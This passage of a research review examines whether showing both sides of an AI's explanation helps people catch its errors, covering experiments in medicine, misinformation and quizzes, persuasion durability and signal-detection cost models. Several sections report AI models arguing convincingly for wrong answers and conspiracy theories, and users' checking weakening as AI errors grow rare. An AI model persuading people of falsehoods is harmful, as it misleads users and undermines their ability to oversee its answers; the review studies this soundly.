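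Few experiments have given practising experts a two-sided explanation. In *From Oracular to Judicial*, Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025) asked 16 spine surgeons and radiologists to look for fractures in 18 difficult X-rays. The doctors first decided alone, then could change their answers after seeing two versions of the image, one highlighting areas that suggested a fracture and the other areas that suggested none. More experienced doctors became significantly more accurate on complex cases (p = 0.045). Less experienced doctors benefited less, and Cabitza and colleagues suggest that the format may have demanded too much mental effort from them.

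That would fit the idea that people need knowledge to weigh two opposing cases. But every doctor saw the X-rays twice, and no group took a second look without the AI or with a one-sided explanation, so experienced doctors might have improved just by looking again.

A larger experiment gave a less favourable result for a related format. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases. Some got a differential diagnosis from GPT-4 that listed five possible conditions in order of likelihood, with reasons for and against each. Others got step-by-step reasoning for a single diagnosis. The step-by-step group was 12.2 points more accurate than radiologists who had no AI (p = 0.001). The differential diagnosis group was 2.5 points more accurate than those without AI,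 which was not a significant difference.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages the differential diagnosis, because GPT-4's single diagnosis was right in 80% of cases, while the condition at the top of its list was right in only 65%. Radiologists who gave equal weight to GPT-4's preferred diagnosis in both formats would therefore have done better with the step-by-step version. The list included the right diagnosis in 80% of cases, but the radiologists still had to pick it out.

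In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) also found no advantage in offering experts several options. They gave 228 American critical care doctors difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and asked them to choose a combination of fluids and drugs to support blood pressure. A panel of five specialists had rated every possible choice. Doctors without AI chose an optimal treatment 47% of the time. The rate was 56% with a single recommendation, 48% with two or three options to consider and 43% with a list of options to avoid. Only the difference between the single recommendation and the options to avoid was statistically significant.

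None of these formats gave arguments for and against a treatment, but the result suggests why experts may have less need than novices to see the other side written out. Doctors who always followed the single recommendations would have been right only 32% of the time. But when the advice was poor, doctors often chose a treatment one step away from it, and these adjusted treatments were much more likely to be optimal. They could work out what was wrong with the recommendation themselves. Seeing several options seemed to make this harder for some doctors, one of whom found it "frustrating to get opposing recommendations with similar confidence".

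Lay people may not use the second side of an explanation even when they have it. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), evidence for and against each option did not improve performance, and many participants did not use the evidence. According to the paper, the decisions Miller had in mind for the framework probably require more specialist knowledge.

Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment had 20 doctors per version, who are still among the few experts to have seen written objections to an AI's diagnosis. Fregosi plans an experiment that will compare one-sided with two-sided explanations, and one AI system with two, and expects the one-sided format to produce more accurate diagnoses. Because the AI will be right in 80% of the one-sided cases, Fregosi would need to report results separately for the cases where it is wrong to show whether either format helps experts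 spot errors.

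## How long do the effects last, and do users judge better without the AI?

A two-sided explanation of why Antarctica is the largest desert could still affect a reader a month later in three ways. They might still believe the answer. They might hold on to it when a friend argues for the Sahara. Or they might be better at judging new answers, and notice without any help that a quiz book names the wrong lake as the world's deepest. Only the third is a lasting gain in discrimination, because people can keep a belief, or resist an argument against it, whether or not it is true.

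### Changed beliefs

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known evidence that a conversation with an AI can change a belief for months. In the study, Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to talk them out of it by answering that evidence in three rounds of conversation, which took about eight minutes. A control group talked with the AI about something else. The format was close to a refutational message, except that the user supplied the opposing arguments.

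In the first of two experiments, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the treatment group than in the control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Costello and colleagues followed up with participants after 10 days and two months, and found no significant change since the end of the conversation. At two months, the estimated change was 0.03 points (95% interval about ±2.3 points). About 14% of participants did not complete the follow-up, but even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points. The second experiment had no follow-up.

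Those figures come from the original paper, which later needed a correction. In 2026 the journal *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which warned readers that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data with 2,044 people in the main analyses, down from 2,190. According to the summary of these data, belief still fell by about 20%, and the drop lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students have also reproduced the paper's results in two independent experiments.

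Other effects of AI persuasion have faded much faster. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), British adults discussed political issues with GPT-4o, and 36% to 42% of the immediate change in their attitudes remained after a month. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), only 14% of the AI's effect remained when researchers contacted participants again. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) compared an AI tutor with a textbook correction of common myths. The tutor worked better at first, but much of its lead was gone after two months. Both groups still did better than a control group.

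The conspiracy conversations may have had a lasting effect partly because of their content. *Just the Facts* (2026) varied the AI's instructions. When the AI had to persuade without evidence or reasoned counterargument, belief fell by only 3.8 points, compared with about 10 points in one of the other versions. Halving the length of the AI's replies made no clear difference. People apparently changed their minds because of what the AI told them, and such changes tend to last longer than changes that depend on who is speaking. But this can't be the whole explanation, because AI systems seem to rely heavily on facts in political arguments too.

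AI can also persuade people of false claims. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had AI models argue for or against a conspiracy theory that participants were unsure about. Across four experiments with 3,996 Americans, the models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it. Participants who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the AI as more informative and reported more trust in AI than those who heard the case against it. A later correction reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to give only accurate information made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies. A lasting change in belief is therefore evidence of better judgement only if the AI was right.

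### Does a gain in credibility last?

If a two-sided format makes a chatbot seem more honest or expert, this advantage may also fade. *The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 54 sets of results in which people received a message from a credible or non-credible source. The studies measured opinions right after the message and again an average of about two weeks later. Excluding one extreme result, the credible source's advantage fell from 0.35 standard deviations to 0.21.

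The size of the advantage depended on what people already thought and knew.

| Audience | Straight after the message | Later |
|---|---|---|
| No prior opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior opinion, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior opinion, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The top row most closely matches someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar subject. If we picked one person at random from each group, the one who heard the credible source would be more persuaded than the one who heard the other source about 70 times in 100 at first, and about 60 times in 100 later. When people received a message with no information about its source, its effect fell by only 0.07, which was not significant. Opinions that rest on a speaker's credibility seem to fade faster than opinions that rest on the message itself.

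This offers limited reassurance about two-sided explanations. Many users decide whether to accept an answer as soon as they have read it, when credibility matters most. They also tend to return to the same chatbot, which reminds them of the source each time.

Two older experiments in the meta-analysis suggest that such reminders matter. In Kelman and Hovland (1953), the credible source's advantage fell from 0.35 to 0.02 after three weeks, but it rose to 0.75 when the researchers reminded people who the source had been. In Weber (1972), the advantage fell from 0.65 to 0.14 over seven weeks when the source appeared twice, but rose from 0.51 to 1.11 when it appeared 22 times. Each of Weber's groups had 20 people or fewer, so these figures are rough.

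If people respond to chatbots the same way, the extra credibility would fade after a single use but could last, or even grow, with daily use.

### Resistance to later arguments

In the experiment by Lumsdaine and Janis, the second speaker challenged the students' new belief after only a week. Maertens and colleagues followed people for about a month, in five experiments with 11,759 participants. They tested three kinds of inoculation:

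- a text that warned people about misinformation on the scientific consensus that humans are causing global warming
- the game *Bad News*
- a short video about the use of emotional language to mislead people

Some participants also received a booster after eight or nine days. The table gives the size of each effect in standard deviations, compared with a control group.

| Inoculation | Straight after | After 8 or 9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
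|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not measured | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44 |

The text lost about half of its effect in the first eight days but only a little more in the next three weeks, which looks like an ordinary forgetting curve. Maertens and colleagues found no sign that protection grew for a few days while people worked out their own defences, as some inoculation researchers had expected.

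The results for the video are less consistent. According to the paper's discussion section, the video and the game are both inoculations whose effects lost statistical significance within two weeks. But in the last and largest experiment, where the figures in the table come from, 78% of the video's effect remained after 29 days.

The outcome measures also differ between rows. For the text, participants read a misleading petition and then estimated what share of scientists agree about global warming. For the game, the reported effect is on ratings of misleading posts, so greater suspicion of all posts could produce it. Only the video experiments tested whether people could tell two kinds of post apart, and the two kinds were manipulative and neutral, not false and true. The main results don't include a separate measure of response bias.

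The text's effect may have lasted longer than the game's because the text dealt with a single claim, which is easier to remember than six techniques. The format probably wasn't the reason, since Maertens and colleagues cite an experiment by Basol and colleagues in which the effects of texts about manipulation techniques faded faster than those of a game about them.

### Memory and boosters

Maertens and colleagues compared McGuire's explanation, that a threat motivates people to defend their beliefs, with the simpler idea that people resist misinformation for as long as they remember what they learned. They gave participants a multiple-choice test on the inoculation and asked how motivated they were to resist misinformation. Memory predicted resistance better than motivation did in all three formats.

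Rereading the text or playing a new version of the game as a booster improved people's memory of the first inoculation but not their motivation. For the video, researchers compared three boosters: the original video again, a reminder of how to spot manipulative language, and a repeated warning about the threat alone. After 29 days, the effect was 0.44 in the reminder group, compared with about 0.25 for the other two boosters and 0.23 with no booster. The warning did not even significantly increase motivation.

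However, the evidence that memory is the main cause of resistance is incomplete. People who remember more may also have paid more attention or known more from the start. The text booster improved memory by 0.74 standard deviations compared with a single reading, but its extra effect on resistance was only 0.19 and not significant. The game booster also improved memory but had no significant effect on people's ratings. If memory were the main cause, such large improvements in it should have increased resistance more clearly.

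A refutational AI explanation resembles the text more than the game or the video, because it raises and answers objections to one specific claim. If its effects last as long as the text's, a user who accepted a wrong answer might still be harder to correct a month later. A user who asked the same question again would read the rebuttal again, which would act as a booster. No experiment has shown this with AI explanations, but it would be simple to test by giving people the correct argument a few weeks after they read the AI's rebuttal of it.

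### Judging new claims alone

Conversations with an AI can affect how people judge later events. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* describes an experiment with 789 Americans in the days after an attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. People who suspected a conspiracy discussed it with an AI that argued against them. Two months later, after a second assassination attempt, they were half as likely as a control group to believe conspiracy theories about it.

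Participants had no AI to help them with the second event, so some effect had carried over from the first. They may have learned to ask for evidence, or they may have become less willing to believe any conspiracy theory. That general disbelief would sometimes mislead them, because some official accounts turn out to be false. To tell these possibilities apart, the researchers would have needed to include some surprising claims that were true.

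A similar problem affects *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026). In that experiment, 400 people either had a conversation that encouraged them to reflect or did a control activity. Intellectual humility, recognising that one's beliefs may be wrong, rose by about 0.4 standard deviations and was just as high two weeks later. A humbler person might check answers more carefully, or might just become less sure of everything.

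Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment Skills*, directly tested how well people judge news without the AI. Their 67 participants, from the United States and Britain, completed three sessions over four weeks. In each session, they judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. Half of these items were fake. They then discussed the same items with GPT-4o and judged them again. Finally, they judged four new items without the AI.

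With the AI's help, accuracy rose by an average of 21 percentage points. But unaided accuracy on the new items at the end of each session was 15.3 points lower in week four than in the first session (p < 0.001). Unaided accuracy at the start of each session fell by 6.8 points, which was not significant (95% interval from a loss of 15.3 points to a gain of 1.7), so a month of practice with the AI did not noticeably improve people's judgement.

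Accuracy on fake items fell by about 13 points every two weeks, while accuracy on real items hardly changed. Rani and colleagues did not report d' or c, but both must have fallen, because people accepted more fake items and about as many real ones. A greater readiness to believe everything would not fully explain this, because it should also have led people to accept more real items, unless they already accepted nearly all of them.

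This doesn't show that the AI caused the decline, because no control group did the same task without an AI. Participants may have put in less effort by the third session, or the later items may have been harder. Each session took about 40 minutes, and the larger drop came at the end, when people were probably most tired. Rani and colleagues also mention fatigue as a possible cause.

The experiment was also small. Of the 105 people recruited, 28 dropped out and 10 failed attention checks, leaving 67. Each person judged only 12 new items after using the AI, four per session. The paper reports 4,536 ratings in total, but 67 people judging 12 items in each of three phases would produce only 2,412, and Rani and colleagues do not explain the difference.

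More importantly for two-sided explanations, this AI argued for only one verdict. It was also nearly certain to be right, because the researchers had removed the six items it misjudged before the experiment began. When participants were wrong at first, they changed their answer in 81% of conversations. They had little reason to learn how to check the AI, and the experiment didn't test the effect of showing them both sides.

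An exploratory analysis by Rani and colleagues offers tentative evidence about opposing arguments. They used a language model to label the AI's strategies in conversations about fake items. When the AI played devil's advocate, people did worse during the conversation (a correlation of −0.56) and tended to do worse on new items afterwards (−0.24). When it asked guiding questions, people did slightly worse during the conversation (−0.18) but better afterwards (0.29).

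These correlations are only weak evidence that questions teach people more than objections do. The AI played devil's advocate in only six of the 48 cases analysed, and may have done so when the user was already struggling. The researchers looked at many strategies, and the result for guiding questions only just reached significance (p = 0.047).

Participants' impressions of what they had learned are also unreliable. Rani and colleagues classed 18 of the 67 as initially sceptical but later feeling that the AI was teaching them to identify false information, although the 67 as a whole had not improved. One of the 18 said in the first session that the AI had taught them nothing, and in week four that it had taught them to compare several sources.

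### What a delayed test would need

The experiments on two-sided AI explanations by Si, Palod and Recchia measured people's judgement while the AI was helping them. Carro and colleagues asked a related question after the debate, but not weeks later. So these results can't show whether reading objections teaches people to find flaws for themselves, makes them more suspicious, or has no effect once the AI is gone.

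A better test would start by having people judge a set of answers without AI help. Over several weeks, one group would then use an AI with one-sided explanations, and another would use the same AI with two-sided explanations of equal length. A third group would see only the AI's answers, and a fourth would do the same tasks without an AI. Rani and colleagues' experiment lacked the fourth group, which would show how much people change through practice or boredom. The AI should sometimes be wrong so that people can learn to catch its errors.

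The final test should come at least a few weeks later, at the start of a session, with new questions and no AI. Half of the answers should be wrong. Different people should see the question sets in different orders, so that an easy set can't pass for learning. Researchers should report d' and c separately, to show whether the objections had taught people to spot errors or only to be cautious. (If participants also received feedback on their decisions, every group would need the same amount, because feedback may improve discrimination by itself.)

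Such a test would need many more judgements than Rani and colleagues collected. If people without the AI accept 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, their d' is about 0.59. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.2 in d', each group would have to judge roughly 1,400 right answers and 1,400 wrong ones, even if every judgement counted as independent. That would take about 70 people per group if each judged 40 answers in the final test. With only four answers each, it would take more than 700 per group, plus extra recruits to cover dropouts.

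## When is a two-sided explanation worth showing?

Objections can help readers only if the arguments for right answers tend to be stronger than the arguments for wrong ones. Otherwise, even a careful reader can't use them to tell which answers are wrong. The benefit of catching errors must also outweigh the harm of rejecting right answers and the time spent reading. That depends mostly on how often the AI is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do.

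### What a second argument could add

The simple model below gives an idea of how much a second side could add, though it doesn't come from any published study and no experiment has tested it. Suppose readers form an impression of how strong each argument is. Arguments for the right answer seem stronger than arguments for a wrong one by μ on average. Within each group, impressions vary around the average with standard deviation σ, because some sound arguments are clumsy and some unsound ones are slick.

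With a one-sided explanation, readers see only the argument for the AI's answer. It seems stronger by μ, on average, when the answer is right, so:

d' with one side = μ/σ

With both sides, readers can compare. The supporting argument beats the objection by μ, on average, when the AI is right, and loses by μ when it is wrong, so the two cases are now 2μ apart. But a comparison of two independent impressions is noisier than a single impression, with a standard deviation of √2·σ. Therefore:

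d' with two sides = 2μ/(√2·σ) = √2·μ/σ

Showing the second side raises d' by about 41%. If μ is half of σ, d' rises from 0.5 to 0.71. If half of the answers are also right, readers with no bias toward accepting or rejecting answers would judge 64% of them correctly, up from 60%. If the AI argues equally well for right and wrong answers, μ is 0 and the second side doesn't raise d'.

The predicted gain in d' from showing two-sided instead of one-sided explanations was 41%. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, that would have raised d' from 0.44 to 0.62, but it rose to 0.54. In the fact-checking experiment by Si and colleagues, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, it would have raised d' from 0.74 to 1.05, but it rose to 0.76. Neither experiment was large enough to distinguish a 41% gain from no gain.

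The formula also assumes that the AI can make a strong case against its own wrong answers. But the AI often gives a wrong answer because it doesn't know the fact that would refute that answer. If its objections to wrong answers are no stronger than its objections to right ones, right and wrong answers are only μ apart, while the noise is still √2·σ, so d' falls to 0.71·μ/σ. That is 29% lower than with a one-sided explanation, and readers would do better to skip the objections.

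### Does the right side argue better?

*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) tests fairly directly whether μ is above zero. In the main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on about half of the questions and the wrong answer on the rest. Quiz takers knew only that the partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

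People who worked alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when Claude argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for the wrong one. Converted with the z function, these two changes are the same size, about 0.40 standard deviations. The quiz takers' d' was therefore 1.06 with Claude, exactly what it was for people working alone. Claude moved them towards whichever answer it was defending. (The paper also says that people followed Claude's truthful arguments 88.6% of the time. That figure should match the 82.4% but doesn't, and using it would give a d' of about 1.3.)

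Human persuaders, who were paid for success, raised accuracy by 7.8 points when they argued for the right answer and lowered it by the same amount when they argued for a wrong one. In a follow-up with the model DeepSeek v3, people were 75.3% accurate on their own, 83.6% with truthful arguments and 57.8% with deceptive ones, so their sensitivity (d') fell from 1.37 to 1.17. The models' instructions identified the right answer, so ignorance can't explain why truthful arguments had no advantage over deceptive ones.

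Liu and colleagues looked for features of the chats that might explain why Claude was more persuasive than people. The most reliable was Claude's use of words such as "completely" and "totally", which an AI can include in arguments for either side.

Experiments on conspiracy theories by Costello and colleagues suggest that telling a model to use only accurate claims could raise μ. A fact-checking system rated 91% of the theories false. With its usual settings, GPT-4o raised belief by 11.9 points when it argued for a theory and lowered belief by 12.9 when it argued against one. When told to use only accurate claims, it raised belief by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11.0.

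Part of the drop came from GPT-4o not arguing for the theory at all in about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to. When it did argue for the theory, it could still mislead people with true statements taken out of context. An instruction to be accurate can also remove only the claims that the model can identify as false. GPT-4o's training data probably included a great deal about these conspiracy theories, but it may have included no comparable information about a question the model answers wrongly.

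In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025), AI models debated 145 moral and other contested questions, with another AI model as judge. Debaters won more often when they defended the position they had consistently chosen beforehand. If models argue better for what they believe, an AI that believes its wrong answer will write a strong case for it and a weak one against it. The debates had no human judges, though, and the evidence is mixed, since a different AI judge rated arguments *against* a model's own position as clearer and more relevant.

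### Measuring whether justifications expose errors

*Justified or Just Convincing?* introduces error verifiability, a measure of whether an AI's justifications help readers tell its right answers from its wrong ones. A rater first judges each answer without the justification. This sorts the answers into four groups, by whether the answer is right and whether the rater accepted it. A rater then judges the answers with the justification, and the score is the average of the rater's accuracy rates in the four groups. A perfect score is 1, and a rater who accepts everything scores 0.5, even if the AI is right 90% of the time.

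Three small AI models acted as raters. In a check with 19 students and 40 mathematics answers, the models agreed moderately with people (a kappa of about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The students judged 83.6% of answers correctly without a justification and 80.9% with one.

Training that made models more accurate hardly changed their verifiability. When raters saw one small model's justifications on school arithmetic, they corrected 72% of their mistaken acceptances, but only 60% after the model had a round of training on human preferences. Among seven models, the most accurate tended to have the lowest verifiability. This suggests that designers can't wait for better models to solve the problem. It doesn't prove that better models write more misleading justifications, because the few questions they get wrong may be the hardest to judge.

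Rewriting justifications in a simpler or more structured style didn't reliably help, and it lowered scores on school arithmetic by up to 0.08. Adding expressions of doubt where the model was least confident worked no better than adding them everywhere. This suggests that objections from a standard prompt may not help either, since they also change how an answer sounds without adding evidence about it.

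Two methods did help, and both added new information. In the first, a model compared the justification with other attempts at the same problem and pointed out where they disagreed. This raised scores by 0.02 to 0.08 in mathematics but didn't reliably help with factual questions. In the second, a stronger model checked each claim and marked the false ones, which raised scores on factual questions by 0.03 to 0.09. However, a company with access to the stronger model might do better to let it answer the question. Disagreement between attempts is a more promising source of objections because it should be more common when the answer is wrong.

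### How often the AI has to be wrong

Even good objections may do more harm than good if the AI rarely makes mistakes. If p is the share of the AI's answers that are right, a user's accuracy is:

accuracy = pH + (1 − p)(1 − F)

In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, adding reasons against the AI's answer lowered users' accuracy by 6.3 points when the answer was right and raised it by 11.1 points when it was wrong. At those rates, the two-sided format gives higher overall accuracy only if the AI is right less than about 64% of the time (11.1/(11.1 + 6.3)). With the figures from Si and colleagues, a loss of 14 points and a gain of 21, the threshold is 60%.

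Accepting every answer without reading anything is harder to beat. Its accuracy is p, which is higher than that of users shown two-sided explanations in the exam experiment once p is above about 62%. Rejecting every answer beats those users if p is below about 41%. So if accepting a wrong answer is as bad as rejecting a right one, two-sided explanations are better than both rules only for an AI that is right between about 41% and 62% of the time. Few companies would release an AI that inaccurate, although a good system may well perform that badly on its hardest questions.

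These thresholds are rough because the fall in acceptance of right answers in the exam experiment was not statistically significant. If objections did not actually reduce that acceptance, the two-sided format would beat the one-sided one however accurate the AI was.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested tools that help people report illegal content online. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who chose the correct legal provision was 28 percentage points higher with a format based on Miller's evaluative AI than with conventional explanations. By the same calculation, if the AI were right 90% of the time, a loss of just over 3 points when it was right would cancel that gain.

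### What an accepted error has to cost

Mistakes are seldom equally bad. Rejecting a right answer about a drug dose may mean a few minutes with a reference book, while accepting a wrong one may harm a patient. The two-sided format has the lower expected cost if:

cost of accepting an error ÷ cost of rejecting a right answer > [p/(1 − p)] × (loss on right answers ÷ gain on wrong ones)

The table shows how large this ratio has to be. The last column gives the point at which users in the exam experiment would do even better by rejecting every answer.

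| AI's accuracy | Two-sided beats one-sided above (Palod and colleagues) | Two-sided beats one-sided above (Si and colleagues) | Rejecting everything is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1.3 | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| 80% | 2.3 | 2.7 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 5.1 | 6.0 | 13.0 |
| 99% | 56 | 66 | 143 |

If the AI is right 90% of the time, accepting an error must be five or six times as harmful as rejecting a right answer for a two-sided explanation to be worth showing. The last column covers very serious decisions. Readers of two-sided explanations in the exam experiment still accepted 47% of wrong answers, so if an error does more than 13 times as much harm as an unnecessary rejection, they shouldn't rely on their own reading and need someone or something else to check the answer.

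### If acceptance rates change

All of these figures depend on H and F staying the same as the AI gets better or worse, and there are several reasons to doubt that they do.

People miss more of what they are looking for when it is rare. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed experiments in which students looked for cancerous cells in images. The students missed 51.1% of these cells when only one image in ten showed one, and the miss rate fell as the cells became more common. According to *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, clinicians also missed breast cancers when only 1% of cases had cancer, though they found the same cancers when half did. Users of a very accurate AI might likewise accept a larger share of its errors than participants in an experiment where half of the answers were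 wrong.

Checking for AI errors also takes effort. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon conclude that as these errors become rarer, employers have to pay people more to keep checking (described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*).

Users also become less willing to follow an AI after they catch its errors. In the quiz experiment, people who had stayed confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one went along with 60.5% of its later arguments, compared with 72.6% otherwise. They showed no such drop with human persuaders. An AI that is often wrong may therefore make users cautious even if its explanations include no objections.

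Users' beliefs about the error rate matter as well as the rate itself. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, had an AI reviewer check drafts containing nine figures each. When the instructions understated the error rate tenfold, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per draft and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of drafts, compared with none when it knew the true rate. People may react less strongly to an understated rate.

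To see how much this could matter, suppose users of both formats in the exam experiment became more accepting by one unit of c, with d' unchanged. The objections would then make users only 2.2 points less likely to accept right answers and 6.4 points less likely to accept wrong ones. The break-even accuracy would rise from 64% to 74%. At 90% accuracy, the objections would be worth showing if accepting an error did more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right answer. So the fixed rates may understate the value of two-sided explanations in use, but correcting for this wouldn't justify them for an accurate AI whose errors do little harm.

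Better judgement adds little when the AI is usually right. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time and a user sets the best possible threshold for accepting its answers. With a d' of 1, nearly twice what the two-sided format achieved in the exam experiment, that user would be right 90.1% of the time, compared with 90% for someone who accepts every answer. With a d' of 2, the user would be right 93% of the time.

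Real users may set their threshold far from the best one. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), where the AI was right 75% of the time, overriding its advice was more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. Richer interfaces changed how often people followed the AI but did not help them tell its correct advice from its incorrect advice.

### What the reading costs

A second side of 250 words, the limit in the exam experiment, takes about a minute to read. If the AI is right 90% of the time, 100 answers include 10 errors, and readers of two-sided explanations would catch about 1.1 more of them than readers of one-sided explanations. They would also reject 5.7 more right answers and spend an extra 100 minutes reading, or 90 minutes for each additional error caught. That figure would be 18 minutes if the AI were right half of the time and 15 hours if it were right 99%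 of the time.

Users might do better to spend that time reading evidence. Based on figures from Si and colleagues, reading Wikipedia passages gives higher accuracy than reading both sides whenever the AI is right more than 25% of the time, although the passages were slow to read and their advantage was not significant.

Links to sources look better still, because in the experiment by Kim and colleagues they helped both when the AI's answer was right and when it was wrong. Such a format has no break-even point, so it is worth showing however accurate the AI is, provided the sources are real and relevant.

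Lijo gives a theoretical reason to make checking faster. In the model, a worker stops checking a draft when another minute is no longer worth it. Suppose an error takes 5 minutes to find on average, 10 minutes to fix, and 600 minutes to deal with if it slips through. Checking is then worth the time only if more than 0.85% of drafts contain an error (5/(600 − 10)). At any error rate above that, a worker who knows the rate lets errors through in 0.85% of drafts. A more accurate AI therefore saves checking time but doesn't improve the finished work until its error rate falls below 0.85%. A source that halved the time needed to find an error would halve the share of drafts with missed errors.

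This extends the explanation based on the effort of checking from mazes to ordinary work, and it gives a practical test for an objection, which is whether it tells the reader what to check. "Some lists put the Sahara first" gives the reader more to think about but nothing to look up. "Compare the areas of the Sahara and Antarctica, and check whether Antarctica gets less than 250 millimetres of precipitation a year" takes no longer to read and shows the reader how to find the error. If the chatbot can link to a table with both figures, the reader may not need the objection.

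### Showing objections only some of the time

A company can show objections with only some of an AI's answers. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time overall. It marks 80% of its answers as confident, and 97% of those are right. It marks the other 20% as doubtful, and 62% of those are right. At the rates from the exam experiment, users who saw objections only with the doubtful answers would catch about three quarters as many extra errors as users who saw them every time. They would also wrongly reject one seventh as many extra right answers and spend one fifth as much extra time reading.

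Such a system needs a way to tell which answers are doubtful. The confidence measures in *Justified or Just Convincing?* were poor guides to which answers needed a warning, at least for small models. Disagreement between two models may be a better guide, as it was for the hotel reviews in the experiment by Reingold and colleagues.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows that an AI's low confidence is not enough to make a second answer worth showing. People were given 122 questions on which an AI had low confidence, of which it had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. Seeing the AI's two most likely answers raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions it got right, but by only 5.3 points, which was not significant, on those it got wrong. Low confidence had identified hard questions, but a second answer without evidence didn't help people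 much when the AI was wrong.

A system could also decide when to show objections based on how much the user trusts the AI. Srinivasan and Thomason got their good results by showing objections only to people who trusted the AI a great deal, but their AI systems were right just 64% or 71% of the time. With a more accurate AI, high trust would more often be deserved, and there would be fewer errors for objections to prevent.

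Designers could also let the AI report that it found no serious objection. An AI may struggle to argue against a right answer, and prompts that demand reasons against every answer hide this potentially useful clue. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate, it failed to argue for conspiracy theories in about 15% of conversations but failed to argue against them in only 0.5%. But an AI that mistakes a wrong answer for a right one would also report no serious objection, and readers might take that as a guarantee. A company could measure this risk before release by comparing how often the message appears with right and wrong answers.
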